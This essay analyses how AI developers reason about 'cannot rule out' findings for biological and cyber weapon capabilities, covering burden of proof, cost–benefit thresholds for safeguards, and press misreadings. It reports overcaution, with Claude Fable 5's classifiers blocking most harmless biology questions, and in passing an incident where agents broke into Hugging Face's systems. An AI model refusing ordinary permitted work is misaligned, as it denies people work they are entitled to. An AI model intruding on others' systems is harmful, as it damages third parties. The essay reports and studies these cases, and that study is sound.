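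### Is the burden the same at higher thresholds?

The written rules were the same in 2025. Before deploying a model it was moving to ASL-3, Anthropic also had to show, using the same procedure, that the model was sufficiently far below the next thresholds. It did this for Opus 4 and concluded that the model did not require ASL-4.

Failing to clear a model would have had very different consequences at the two levels, though. When Anthropic could not clear Opus 4 for ASL-2, it had ASL-3 safeguards to apply. It had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards for weapons, and had only promised to add more information about them later. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, notes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Under version 2.2,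 Anthropic could use interim measures first, but would withdraw the model if they proved inadequate.

Anthropic therefore had much more to lose from being unable to rule out ASL-4. Its policy described the second assessment as a way "to confirm that further safeguards are not necessary", which suggests that it expected a reassuring answer. This doesn't show that Anthropic was lenient, because ASL-4 was a much higher threshold and Opus 4's results weren't close enough to it to test how Anthropic would have handled real doubt.

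By 2026 the doubt had grown. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview card that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1, and it applied its classifiers. It also wrote that the model did not pass CB-2, and that the risk from novel weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone, though "with substantial uncertainty". In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2.

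Anthropic thus treated its models as over the CB-1 threshold and under the CB-2 threshold, although it had doubts about both. This may be because the models are further from CB-2, so less doubt remains. Or the burden of proof may have reversed, so that Anthropic will not consider CB-2 crossed until someone shows that it has been.

The evidence on Mythos Preview partly supports the first explanation. Experts who questioned the model found it very good at combining published research but weak at work that required new approaches. It overcomplicated plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. In one trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical shortcomings, as did the plans the model produced by itself. Experts, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios.

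Other results were less reassuring. Mythos Preview was the first model to come close to leading experts at designing and modelling biological sequences. Anthropic also acknowledged that the model had saturated many of its most objective tests, which left the company more dependent on judgement. Given these results, an assessor who had to prove that the model was below CB-2 would have had a harder task than one who could wait for proof that it was above.

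Anthropic has taken precautions against capabilities that it judged its models not to have. According to gentic.news, an AI news site, the company concluded that Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet introduced protective measures for both. It had done something similar in February for a threshold outside biology, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult", and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

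The gentic.news article argues that because these capabilities are hard to measure, assessments are biased towards the verdict "not crossed". That is true if someone has to show that a model has crossed the threshold, since poor tests favour the side without the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, the same difficulty created the opposite bias, because a company that could not measure a capability well could not rule it out.

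### How the definition of CB-2 changed

A developer can also change what it has to prove. Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, three months after introducing it.

| | February 2026 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
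| How much help | the model can "significantly help" | the model can replace scarce expertise, so that the team need not recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Possible harm | far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The original wording had caused a problem within weeks. Anthropic conceded in the Mythos Preview card that, under a "very literal reading", that model and many others already gave "significant help" to the people concerned, simply by making them more productive. It argued that CB-2 was meant to mark a major change, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, rather than this kind of help. It expected to revise the policy accordingly, and did so seven weeks later. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, labels the change a clarification, but Anthropic wrote in its own changelog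 that the update "revises" the threshold.

Under the revised threshold, a model has to do much more for its users, but the weapon does not have to be as destructive, since harm on the scale of COVID-19 is enough. The new definition also uses the best AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline. Without one, a developer could argue that each new model adds little to what the previous one offered, and a series of small improvements could add up to the threshold without any one of them crossing it.

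This can reasonably be called a clarification. Anthropic had announced its interpretation before changing the text, and if ordinary productivity gains could cross the threshold, crossing it would have revealed nothing about weapons. Anthropic also had to decide what "significantly" meant, and it did so.

But Anthropic made that decision after a model had arguably met the original wording. Version 2.2 had described a capability threshold as a "prespecified" level, which prevents a company from setting the threshold after seeing a model's results. Someone reading the 2025 rule literally could have insisted that Anthropic act as though Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold. Changing the definition can have the same effect as lowering the standard of proof, even if the company has good reasons for the change.

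Anthropic had also changed its security requirements in May 2025, shortly before the Opus 4 decision. ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. The argument is plausible, but the change made it easier for Anthropic to show that its security met the standard.

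### Who decides whether the case is proved?

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model is unlikely to cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how the company had established this. Anthropic relied mainly on experts' impressions of the model's weaknesses in judgement, original ideas and technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

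The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, which involves designing RNA sequences, had not brought out the model's full ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times as many resources. If so, the model's score is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because it might have done better with more resources.

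They objected most strongly to the lack of outside checks. METR had tested Mythos 5.1's ability to accelerate AI research, but Anthropic had disclosed no comparable independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities. In April, Anthropic had at least listed these capabilities among the areas in which outside groups, including government organisations, tested Mythos Preview.

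The reviewers accept that the conclusion is probably true but do not think Anthropic has done enough to prove it, and these two views are consistent. "Probably true" is enough for a best estimate, but it might not meet a burden of proof like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy, depending on how much weight a reader gives to "unlikely" and how much to "strong evidence".

Unlike the side with the burden of proof in court, which has to convince someone else, Anthropic has mostly had to convince itself. Under both its old and new policies, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after feedback from other staff and sometimes outsiders. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members.

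Anthropic accepts that this is not ideal. It writes in version 3.4 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Version 3.0 already required an outside review in some cases, but only for "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently identifies by how much they can automate or accelerate AI research. A model could therefore be far better at biology than any before it and still not require an outside review. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review.

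## Is it a rule for when to act?

A developer that accepts the burden of proof still has to decide how small a probability is small enough to ignore. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the answer depends on the safeguards' drawbacks and the harm they would prevent.

Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the expected loss that the safeguards would avert if the capability is real. A developer that adds the safeguards pays C whether or not the model is dangerous. A developer that leaves them out saves C but faces an expected loss of p × L. Adding them is better when:

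p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

The ratio C / L is the action threshold. If C is 1 and L is 100, in the same units, the threshold is 1%. An assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has the capability expects to lose 5 without the safeguards and 1 with them, so they should add the safeguards even though the model probably lacks the capability. A measure with a C of 10, such as a long delay, has a threshold of 10% if it would avert the same loss, so a 5% chance doesn't justify it.

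| Probability of the capability | Expected loss without the measure | Safeguards costing 1 | Delay costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | don't add | don't delay |
| 5% | 5 | add | don't delay |
| 20% | 20 | add | delay |

The table shows each measure by itself. If the cheap safeguards already avert 90 of the 100, a delay can avert only the remaining 10. A delay that costs 10 would then have no net benefit, even if the capability were certain.

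The threshold also depends on whose losses count. In the earlier invented example of a yearly attack, a model that certainly had the capability would cause about 500 expected deaths a year. Classifiers that cut an attacker's chance of getting help by 90% would avert 450 of them. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, L is $4.5 billion a year, and classifiers costing $45 million a year have an action threshold of 1%. But the developer would bear only a small part of that loss. If it counted only $450 million of damage to its own business, its threshold would rise to 10%, and it would leave out safeguards the public would want.

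### What a precaution reveals

If a developer decides this way and announces that it has added safeguards, readers can infer that it judged p to be above its action threshold. They can't infer p itself without knowing the threshold, because a developer with a threshold of 0.1% could make the same announcement as one with a threshold of 10%.

None of the developers discussed so far has published its threshold for biology. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives a reason: Anthropic had no solid real-world statistics from which to quantify the risk, and nobody could yet make confident numerical statements about the expected damage. Anthropic still weighed costs against benefits, without putting a number on either, and refused to read its policy as requiring measures with "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits".

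Even the inference that p was above the threshold can be wrong, because safeguards may have other benefits. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it said that acting early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them. If those benefits were at least as large as the safeguards' drawbacks, adding them made sense at any probability. Similarly, OpenAI had already put early versions of its biology safeguards on models such as o3, which it considered below the High threshold, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

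A developer's decision not to take a precaution is also informative. A developer that adds classifiers and then releases the model has presumably decided that p is too low to justify withholding it. With the example's thresholds, p would be between 1% and 10%, but an outsider would need to know both thresholds to work this out.

OpenAI designed its capability levels partly as rules for action. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High and Critical as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. When OpenAI treats a launch as High, it announces which commitments it will follow.

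An assessor could set ε, the probability below which a capability counts as ruled out, equal to the action threshold, C / L. "We cannot rule it out" would then mean that the precaution is worth its cost. Two developers with identical evidence might then report opposite findings only because one had cheaper classifiers.

### Why the stakes should not change the probability

A successful biological attack would be far worse than a large number of needless refusals. This asymmetry is a good reason to act on weak evidence, and in the formula it appears as a large L, which lowers the threshold. It is not a reason to think that a model is more capable. People insure their houses because a fire would ruin them, even if they believe their house will almost certainly never burn down.

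An assessor who raises the probability of harm, p, because the stakes are high counts the stakes twice, once in p and once in the loss, L. Suppose the evidence supports a p of 0.5%, the cost of safeguards, C, is 1, and L is 100. The expected loss is 0.5, less than the safeguards cost. If the assessor reports 2% "to be on the safe side", the expected loss becomes 2 and the safeguards seem worthwhile, although nothing about the model or the possible harm has changed.

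The inflated figure would also mislead other people. A health ministry deciding whether to stockpile vaccines has its own costs and potential losses to weigh, so it needs the assessor's unadjusted probability to apply its own threshold. If the developer has already added a safety margin to p and the ministry then adds another, neither will know how cautious the final decision is.

In June 2025, OpenAI distinguished between how certain it was of the danger and whether it should act. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about weapons development and could not definitively predict misuse, but said it wanted to prepare anyway "given the stakes". It also rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The same distinction explains how Epoch AI could largely endorse Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 without finding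 strong evidence of the danger.

### What biology safeguards cost

The amount of computing that classifiers need has fallen quickly. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model. On 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

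A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a system that flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A detector that needs little computing screens every exchange using the model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system uses a fortieth of the computing of an earlier design, which used about 50% more than the previous generation. If the previous generation added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds about 1%.

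The cheaper a safeguard is, the lower the probability of harm needed to justify using it. If computing were the only cost and the loss averted stayed the same, cutting the cost to a fortieth would lower a threshold of 1% to 0.025%. A developer's decision to run classifiers therefore reveals less about its view of the danger than it did in May 2025.

Besides requiring computing power, the classifiers block some harmless questions, and an average across all users understates how often this happens to biologists. Anthropic found that retraining its classifiers to resist newly discovered attacks raised the share of harmless advanced biology questions they wrongly blocked in a test set from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic lets some organisations with a legitimate need use its models without the real-time classifiers, but it vets each of them by hand.

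The drawbacks were much greater for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's own apps sent blocked queries to a less capable Claude model. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that one user got no answer from Fable to "Tell me about mitochondria". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, could not get it to answer anything and suspected the biology in his chat history was the cause. Anthropic said it had initially been "necessary to be overly conservative". In July, a notice in the product still described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now", according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026).

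In an informal test by seconds0, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions, including every question on high-school biology but only 73% of those on virology. The sample was small, and the test covered a single point in time for a system that Anthropic could change whenever it chose. Still, classifiers that block school biology more often than virology are stopping many questions that no attacker would need to ask.

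Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision as a trade-off. Anthropic knew the block would frustrate legitimate users but considered it worthwhile because misuse could be catastrophic. A more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Fable still refused work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers could not rely on it.

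How much users lost to the safeguards depends on the alternative. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries triggered the safeguards, with those for biology, cybersecurity and AI development combined. He thought the realistic alternative was no Fable at all. If every query matters equally, losing 5% of them for two months is as bad as delaying the model by three days. Biologists could fairly object to this, because they lost nearly all of their queries while most other users lost hardly any.

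Blocking also made the model harder to study. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, outside evaluators had to search logs to find out which answers came from the fallback model. Those who used Anthropic's API got outright refusals by default. A precaution can therefore slow the independent research that might show whether it is necessary.

Anthropic was also more certain of the danger than it had been with Opus 4. In August it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. In June, by thezvi's account, it was unsure whether the underlying model passed CB-1 and called CB-2 a close decision. A higher probability of harm can justify a more restrictive measure, so the broad block doesn't show that Anthropic had become more cautious at a given level of risk.

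### Objections to acting on a possibility

A developer that announces a precaution without giving a probability doesn't have to defend an estimate. If one developer adds safeguards and another doesn't, a critic can't tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about the costs. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of making "strong public claims about biological risk" on poor public evidence. The post is polemical, but a company that published its estimate and reasoning could answer it better.

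ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticized OpenAI because the framework generally did not say how much assurance its safeguards had to provide, and because OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The second gap mattered by August 2026 because OpenAI's models were already approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds while it was revising the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

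Developers can reply that an invented number would be worse than none, and Anthropic's remark about the lack of statistics supports them. But a decision implies limits on the numbers even if nobody writes them down. A company that spends $45 million a year on safeguards because of a 2% chance that its model has the capability must think the safeguards would avert at least $2.25 billion of harm a year if it does. Anyone told the spending and the probability could argue about whether that is plausible.

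Another difficulty is that nobody knows L or the full C, which includes lost sales, researchers' wasted time and, if restrictions slow medical research, lives. If C is 1 but L could be anything from 10 to 1,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 0.1%, and a belief of 5% would not settle what to do.

This is less of a problem for low-cost measures. An assessor who puts the probability at 5% can justify safeguards that cost 1 by showing that L is above 20, which may be possible with a very rough estimate. Justifying a delay that costs 10 would require showing that L is above 200. Developers can therefore defend inexpensive classifiers without resolving every dispute about pandemics, but they need better estimates before they restrict a whole field of science.

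If a mere possibility of harm were enough to require precautions, developers would also have no point at which they could stop adding them. Hardly anyone can prove that a new model is harmless in every respect, and a developer could always imagine an attack that needed another safeguard. The formula avoids this because it requires precautions only when the probability of harm exceeds C / L, and the probability for a spelling checker would not.

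It works less well when the possible loss is enormous. If L were a million times C, the threshold would be 0.0001%. In the earlier example of a useful biology test, each failure by the model reduced the odds of the capability tenfold. If the probability started at 5%, the model would have to fail five such independent tests to bring it below that threshold. Real biology tests overlap too much to provide this evidence, so a developer that believed L was that large would hardly ever clear a model.

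Assessors can limit the problem by asking what each additional measure would achieve and by counting serious losses on both sides. Anthropic did some of this for ASL-3. It focused on the most likely routes to a weapon and did not require its safeguards to be completely effective or to cover every improbable route. This gave it a point at which to stop adding safeguards, although Anthropic again decided for itself which routes to treat as improbable.

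Defenders of early precautions can also point out that developers can reverse them, as Anthropic said it might do with ASL-3, whereas nobody can undo an attack. Reversibility lowers the threshold for acting when the alternative is harder to reverse. Suppose a year of safeguards causes a loss of 1, and the developer will know for certain after three months whether a model has the capability. If it doesn't, the developer can drop the safeguards after a loss of only 0.25.

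Once the developer publishes the model's weights, it can never add safeguards. If publishing them would cause a loss of 100 if the capability is real, the threshold for keeping the weights private and the safeguards on falls from 1% to about 0.25%. But if the developer could add safeguards just as easily after three months, the cost and the loss at stake in the meantime would both be a quarter as large, so the threshold would still be 1%.

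Developers have relaxed biology precautions more often than they have removed them. Anthropic made Fable's classifiers narrower, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a programme, developed with the US government, to give scientists access to the biology capabilities of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Claude Mythos 5.2* later invited life scientists to apply for access through a verification scheme. These changes reduce the burden on legitimate researchers without requiring anyone to decide that the models are safe. Removing a precaution would require evidence that the model lacks the capability, which biology tests seldom provide.

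### OpenAI's response to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same phrase about cybersecurity in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI compared the decision with its preparations the year before for High capability in biology and said it was applying the same principle.

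OpenAI immediately paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. This was a much more burdensome response than putting classifiers on a finished product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it covered. Eleven days after the finding, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused.

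The finding about Astra did not cause all of this disruption. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after agents using another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed why a developer might restrict a cyber-capable model before release. Such a model can cause harm by itself during testing, whereas the biology thresholds mostly concern people who would use a model's advice. Pausing internal work therefore prevents more harm in cybersecurity than in biology, which can justify greater disruption even when the probability of harm is the same.

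OpenAI resolved its doubt in 25 days. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It was the first model to which OpenAI had given the designation, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Cybersecurity testers can run an attack on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but no one can safely run the equivalent test with a biological weapon, so a "cannot rule out" finding in biology may stand for years.

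OpenAI loosened some restrictions even as it became more certain of the danger. On 28 August, four days before the announcement, it restarted the large training run it had paused. It also planned to release Astra soon, at first limiting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It believed the new safeguards had by then reduced the risk enough, so further delay would have prevented a much smaller loss than at the start of August.

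## How is the phrase misread?

Journalists, policy analysts and bloggers repeat "cannot rule out" findings in their own words. Some report that the model can help someone make a weapon. Others take the finding as an admission that a company has released a dangerous product, or as a sign that there is little to worry about. Many repeat it accurately, so a list of misreadings doesn't show how common they are.

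### Reports on Claude Opus 4

In the opening paragraph of its May 2025 announcement (reproduced by Longterm Wiki), Anthropic called the ASL-3 safeguards "a precautionary and provisional action" and wrote that it needed more detailed study to assess the model's risk conclusively.

On the day of the release, Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in TIME that the newest AI models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons". The source was Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who talked about someone trying to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID and said that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Kaplan explained the finding itself further down the article. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", he said, but it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule it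 out.

Both remarks contain a hedge, but the one about COVID is more vivid. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, quoted it in a newsletter, where another newsletter writer found it. In *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*, Coffey then stated as fact what Kaplan had called a possibility. The headline of Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* kept the word "could" but described AI models creating biological weapons themselves, whereas Anthropic's threshold was about models helping people to do so.

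A less obvious mistake appeared in Fortune a month later. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*, mentioned Opus 4 as background and said that models at ASL-3 "meet more dangerous capability thresholds". Anthropic had given Opus 4 the safeguards that a model above such a threshold would need, but had not determined that Opus 4 met one.

Anthropic's own terminology made this mistake easy. Its 2023 policy called ASL-3 the "next level of risk", so a model itself could be at ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company redefined the levels in October 2024 to refer to sets of safeguards. Nolan's sentence would have been a fair description under the older meaning.

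*The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, a question on a play-money prediction market, asks whether misuse or autonomy will be the reason a model first reaches that level. The answer depends on the first clear disclosure that Anthropic has trained a model and "found it to qualify for ASL-3". When a user asked whether the announcement about Opus 4 counted, the question's creator thought it was a close call but decided that it did not count yet, because Anthropic had not determined whether the model had passed the threshold.

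Leaving the market open was reasonable, though someone could defend closing it. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for any model the company could not clear, and it could not clear Opus 4, so in one sense the model did qualify. Traders put the chance of misuse coming first at 90%, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the probability that Opus 4 is dangerous.

Obsolete's subtitle says that Anthropic "released a model it classified as risky". Anthropic had not classified the model that way, and the tests that caused the most concern included versions of the model without the released product's safeguards. Near the end, the article reports the finding correctly, including the word "precautionary".

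The article's main complaint does not depend on the subtitle. In 2023 Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, including the test results that would serve as warning signs. The policy in force in May 2025 described capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those warning signs. Anthropic could have replied that the promise was not yet due, since it did not know whether it had reached ASL-3. Its spokesperson instead called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the later revision.

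The Stack, a technology news site, both overstated and understated Anthropic's findings. It reported that Anthropic had classified both Claude 4 models as Level 3, although Anthropic had cleared Sonnet 4. It then wrote that "a close read suggests that the risks remain low", and wondered whether the warning was useful marketing. As evidence, it quoted Anthropic's view that both models were "still substantially far away" from accelerating computational work on pathogen design. That view came from Anthropic's tests for ASL-4, which concerned state weapons programmes, so it does not show that the models were far from helping a novice with a known pathogen.

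Inconclusive evidence of a capability does not show that the overall risk from Opus 4 was low, though it may well have been, because an attack requires much more than a capable model. OpenAI's July 2025 wording about ChatGPT agent can be misread in the same way. A reader who overlooks the word "definitive" will think there was "no evidence", although seven outside experts had seen substantial potential for uplift in the model.

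"Ruled out" can also sound more final than it is. Anthropic "ruled out" ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, although the evidence was mixed. Similarly, in AuntMinnieEurope's *Why we are not in the business of exclusion*, a radiologist complains that otherwise sensible colleagues say a normal CT scan has "excluded" a disease, when virtually no radiological test is accurate enough to do that.

Other writers described the Opus 4 finding accurately. NBC News Clone's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures to limit risk*, an adaptation of an NBC News story, said that the measures were a precaution and that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the benchmark. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quoted the 2.53× uplift from the planning trial and Anthropic's comment on how close that result was to the limit. Epoch AI quoted Anthropic's reasoning at length before criticising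 the company's tests.

Perrigo and Obsolete were also accurate in the details. Most of the errors were in headlines, subtitles and background sentences, where a writer has little room for "has not yet determined whether". The writers who overstated the finding replaced "might" with "does", rather than claiming that the model could *probably* help an attacker.

### The International AI Safety Report 2026

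Many policymakers will have read the finding in a summary rather than in a system card. The most authoritative summary is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes the 2025 releases at least five times, in slightly different words.

| Part of the Report | The hedge | What the models might do |
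|---|---|---|
| Key developments | "could not rule out" | "meaningfully help novices develop such weapons" |
| Executive summary | "could not exclude" | "assist novices in developing such weapons" |
| Introduction | "unable to confidently rule out" | "assist novices with weapon development" |
| Biology section, key points | "unable to exclude" | "meaningfully assist novices in creating biological weapons" |
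| Biology section, main text | "could not rule out" | "assist novices in weapons development" |

Three of the five versions leave out "meaningfully". Taken literally, the finding then means almost nothing, because any chatbot that can explain what a virus is could assist a novice a little, and no developer could rule that out. But readers who don't know how the developers define their thresholds probably won't notice that the claim is weaker, because help with a biological weapon sounds serious even without the adverb.

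People repeat different versions of the phrase depending on which part of the Report they read. The press release, which AAP published as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, kept both "could not rule out" and "meaningfully". So did BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a policy analysis. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a post on a small blog, quoted the executive summary correctly but then stated that the Report "does make clear that the capability exists". It also put the passage under the heading "The Models They Couldn't Release", although the companies had released the models.

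Some summaries left out the finding. ASIS, an association of security professionals, described how AI could help attackers and then wrote that developers had added safeguards "to try to prevent this type of abuse". CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* also presented the safeguards as a response to the danger. Neither account is false, but a reader could conclude that the companies had found a definite problem and fixed it. ASIS later explained why the risk is hard to measure. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, on a law firm's blog, kept the Report's warning of "substantial uncertainty".

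*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report as having shown "new evidence" for potential risks such as biological attacks. This is defensible, since Bengio and colleagues do describe new test results. But "new evidence" could mean evidence that the danger is real, or evidence that only makes it harder to dismiss.

The Report's own wording adds to the confusion in a few places. The executive summary puts the sentence saying that developers could not exclude the possibility under the heading "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing". The biology section mentions a "real-world uplift study" in which AI gave substantial assistance, but this was Anthropic's planning trial of Opus 4, in which participants only wrote plans. The Report uses "real-world" for any study that compares people with and without AI, and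 it calls the tasks proxies and asks for larger studies. But a reader who skips the definition might imagine people working in a laboratory.

The one-sentence summaries also merge three different findings. Anthropic couldn't rule out a need for ASL-3, OpenAI lacked definitive evidence of High capability, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off an early warning. A box in the biology section describes each company separately but slightly changes Anthropic's finding. According to the box, Anthropic could not rule out that *further testing* would find definitive evidence, but Anthropic had written about the model's risks, not the results of future tests.

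The box also doesn't mention that Google DeepMind later found Deep Think to be below its threshold. The company reported this in November 2025, early enough for the Report to include it, since the Report covers evidence published before December. The Report's summary remains true because it describes what the company knew when it released the model. But if the Report had included the later finding, readers in 2026 could have learned that one of the three doubts had been resolved.

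An interim update from October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had instead described developers as taking "a precautionary approach" by adding safeguards "despite incomplete evidence about real-world risks". This wording presents the safeguards as the companies' choice, which makes them harder to mistake for a test result.

### How a hedge hardens

A finding can also come to sound more certain over time without anyone making an obvious mistake. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. By 2026 it was treating later models as having CB-1 capabilities. The news site gentic.news then reported that Anthropic had concluded Claude Mythos 5 met CB-1, while thezvi wrote that the company was unsure. Someone who cites only the gentic.news article will describe the capability as established, when Anthropic may have assumed it as a precaution.

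Following one model at a time shows how much of this reflects new evidence. There is little new evidence that Opus 4 can help a novice. Anthropic reported no new human trial when it updated the model, and Active Site's laboratory trial was inconclusive but slightly reassuring. Anyone who now says Opus 4 can help make a weapon is therefore making a stronger claim than Anthropic did, on evidence that has hardly changed.

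The evidence about newer models has changed much more, as the results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview show. Anthropic's August 2026 statement that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift is a positive claim and no longer a hedge. A journalist who writes in late 2026 that AI models can help with biological weapons has better support than one who wrote it in May 2025.

Under some of the newer wording, however, a precaution applies to a model because it applied to a less capable one, as it did to Claude Opus 5 after Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the probability that Sonnet 4.6 had the capability was 20%, the comparison shows only that the probability for Opus 5 is at least 20%. After several such steps, readers may believe that a long line of models has the capability, though no one has established that any of them does.

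The prediction market's creator promised to count a model only if Anthropic "claims to have passed" its CBRN threshold. A direct statement that a model has reached the threshold would meet that condition, but "We treat the model as having CB-1 capabilities" does not, however many models Anthropic says it about.

### Experiments on similar phrases

Press coverage shows how writers reported the finding, but not how readers understood it. No study appears to have tested how people interpret AI safety reports. The nearest evidence comes from radiology, where doctors often write that they "cannot exclude" cancer.

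*For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear* (Ridley, 2016) describes a survey in which 115 patients and 59 radiologists read ten phrases from radiology reports and estimated the likelihood of cancer from each one. They chose from five answers: 0–25%, 26–50%, 51–75%, 76–99% and 100%. For "metastatic disease cannot be excluded" (metastatic disease is cancer that has spread), the median answer in both groups was 26–50%.

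The patients still took the phrase somewhat more seriously than the radiologists did, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers numbered the answers from 1 to 5. The patients averaged 2.23, according to Diagnostic Imaging, and the radiologists averaged about 1.75, judging by the interval Ridley reports. If each answer stands for the middle of its range, these averages correspond to a little over 40% for patients and about 30% for radiologists. This conversion is rough and does not come from the researchers.

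The published version of the study, *Interpretive Differences Between Patients and Radiologists Regarding the Diagnostic Confidence* (Mityul, Gilcrease-Garcia and colleagues, 2017), reported that patients and radiologists both gave "cannot exclude cancer" the lowest likelihood of all the phrases, so people seem to recognise it as a weak statement. Yet an average estimate of around 40% is far higher than 2% or so, a likelihood at which the phrase would still be true. An AI developer that uses similar words for a small chance may lead readers to imagine a much larger one.

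Readers of a system card might assign the phrase a higher or lower probability than these patients did. People waiting for a scan often have a medical reason to think cancer is possible, which could have raised their answers. The answer options were also coarse. Someone who took the phrase to mean 1% and someone who took it to mean 20% would both have chosen 0–25%.

In a similar survey of radiologists and primary care physicians, the lowest answer they could choose was again 0–25%. The abstract of *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists* nevertheless says that many in both groups chose "a 0% likelihood" for "cannot exclude metastatic disease", although that answer allowed for a chance of up to one in four.

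People also underestimate how much interpretations vary. In 1988 the psychologists Brun and Teigen asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average, the ranges contained less than 65%. Staff who write a system card may similarly assume that most readers understand a phrase as they do.

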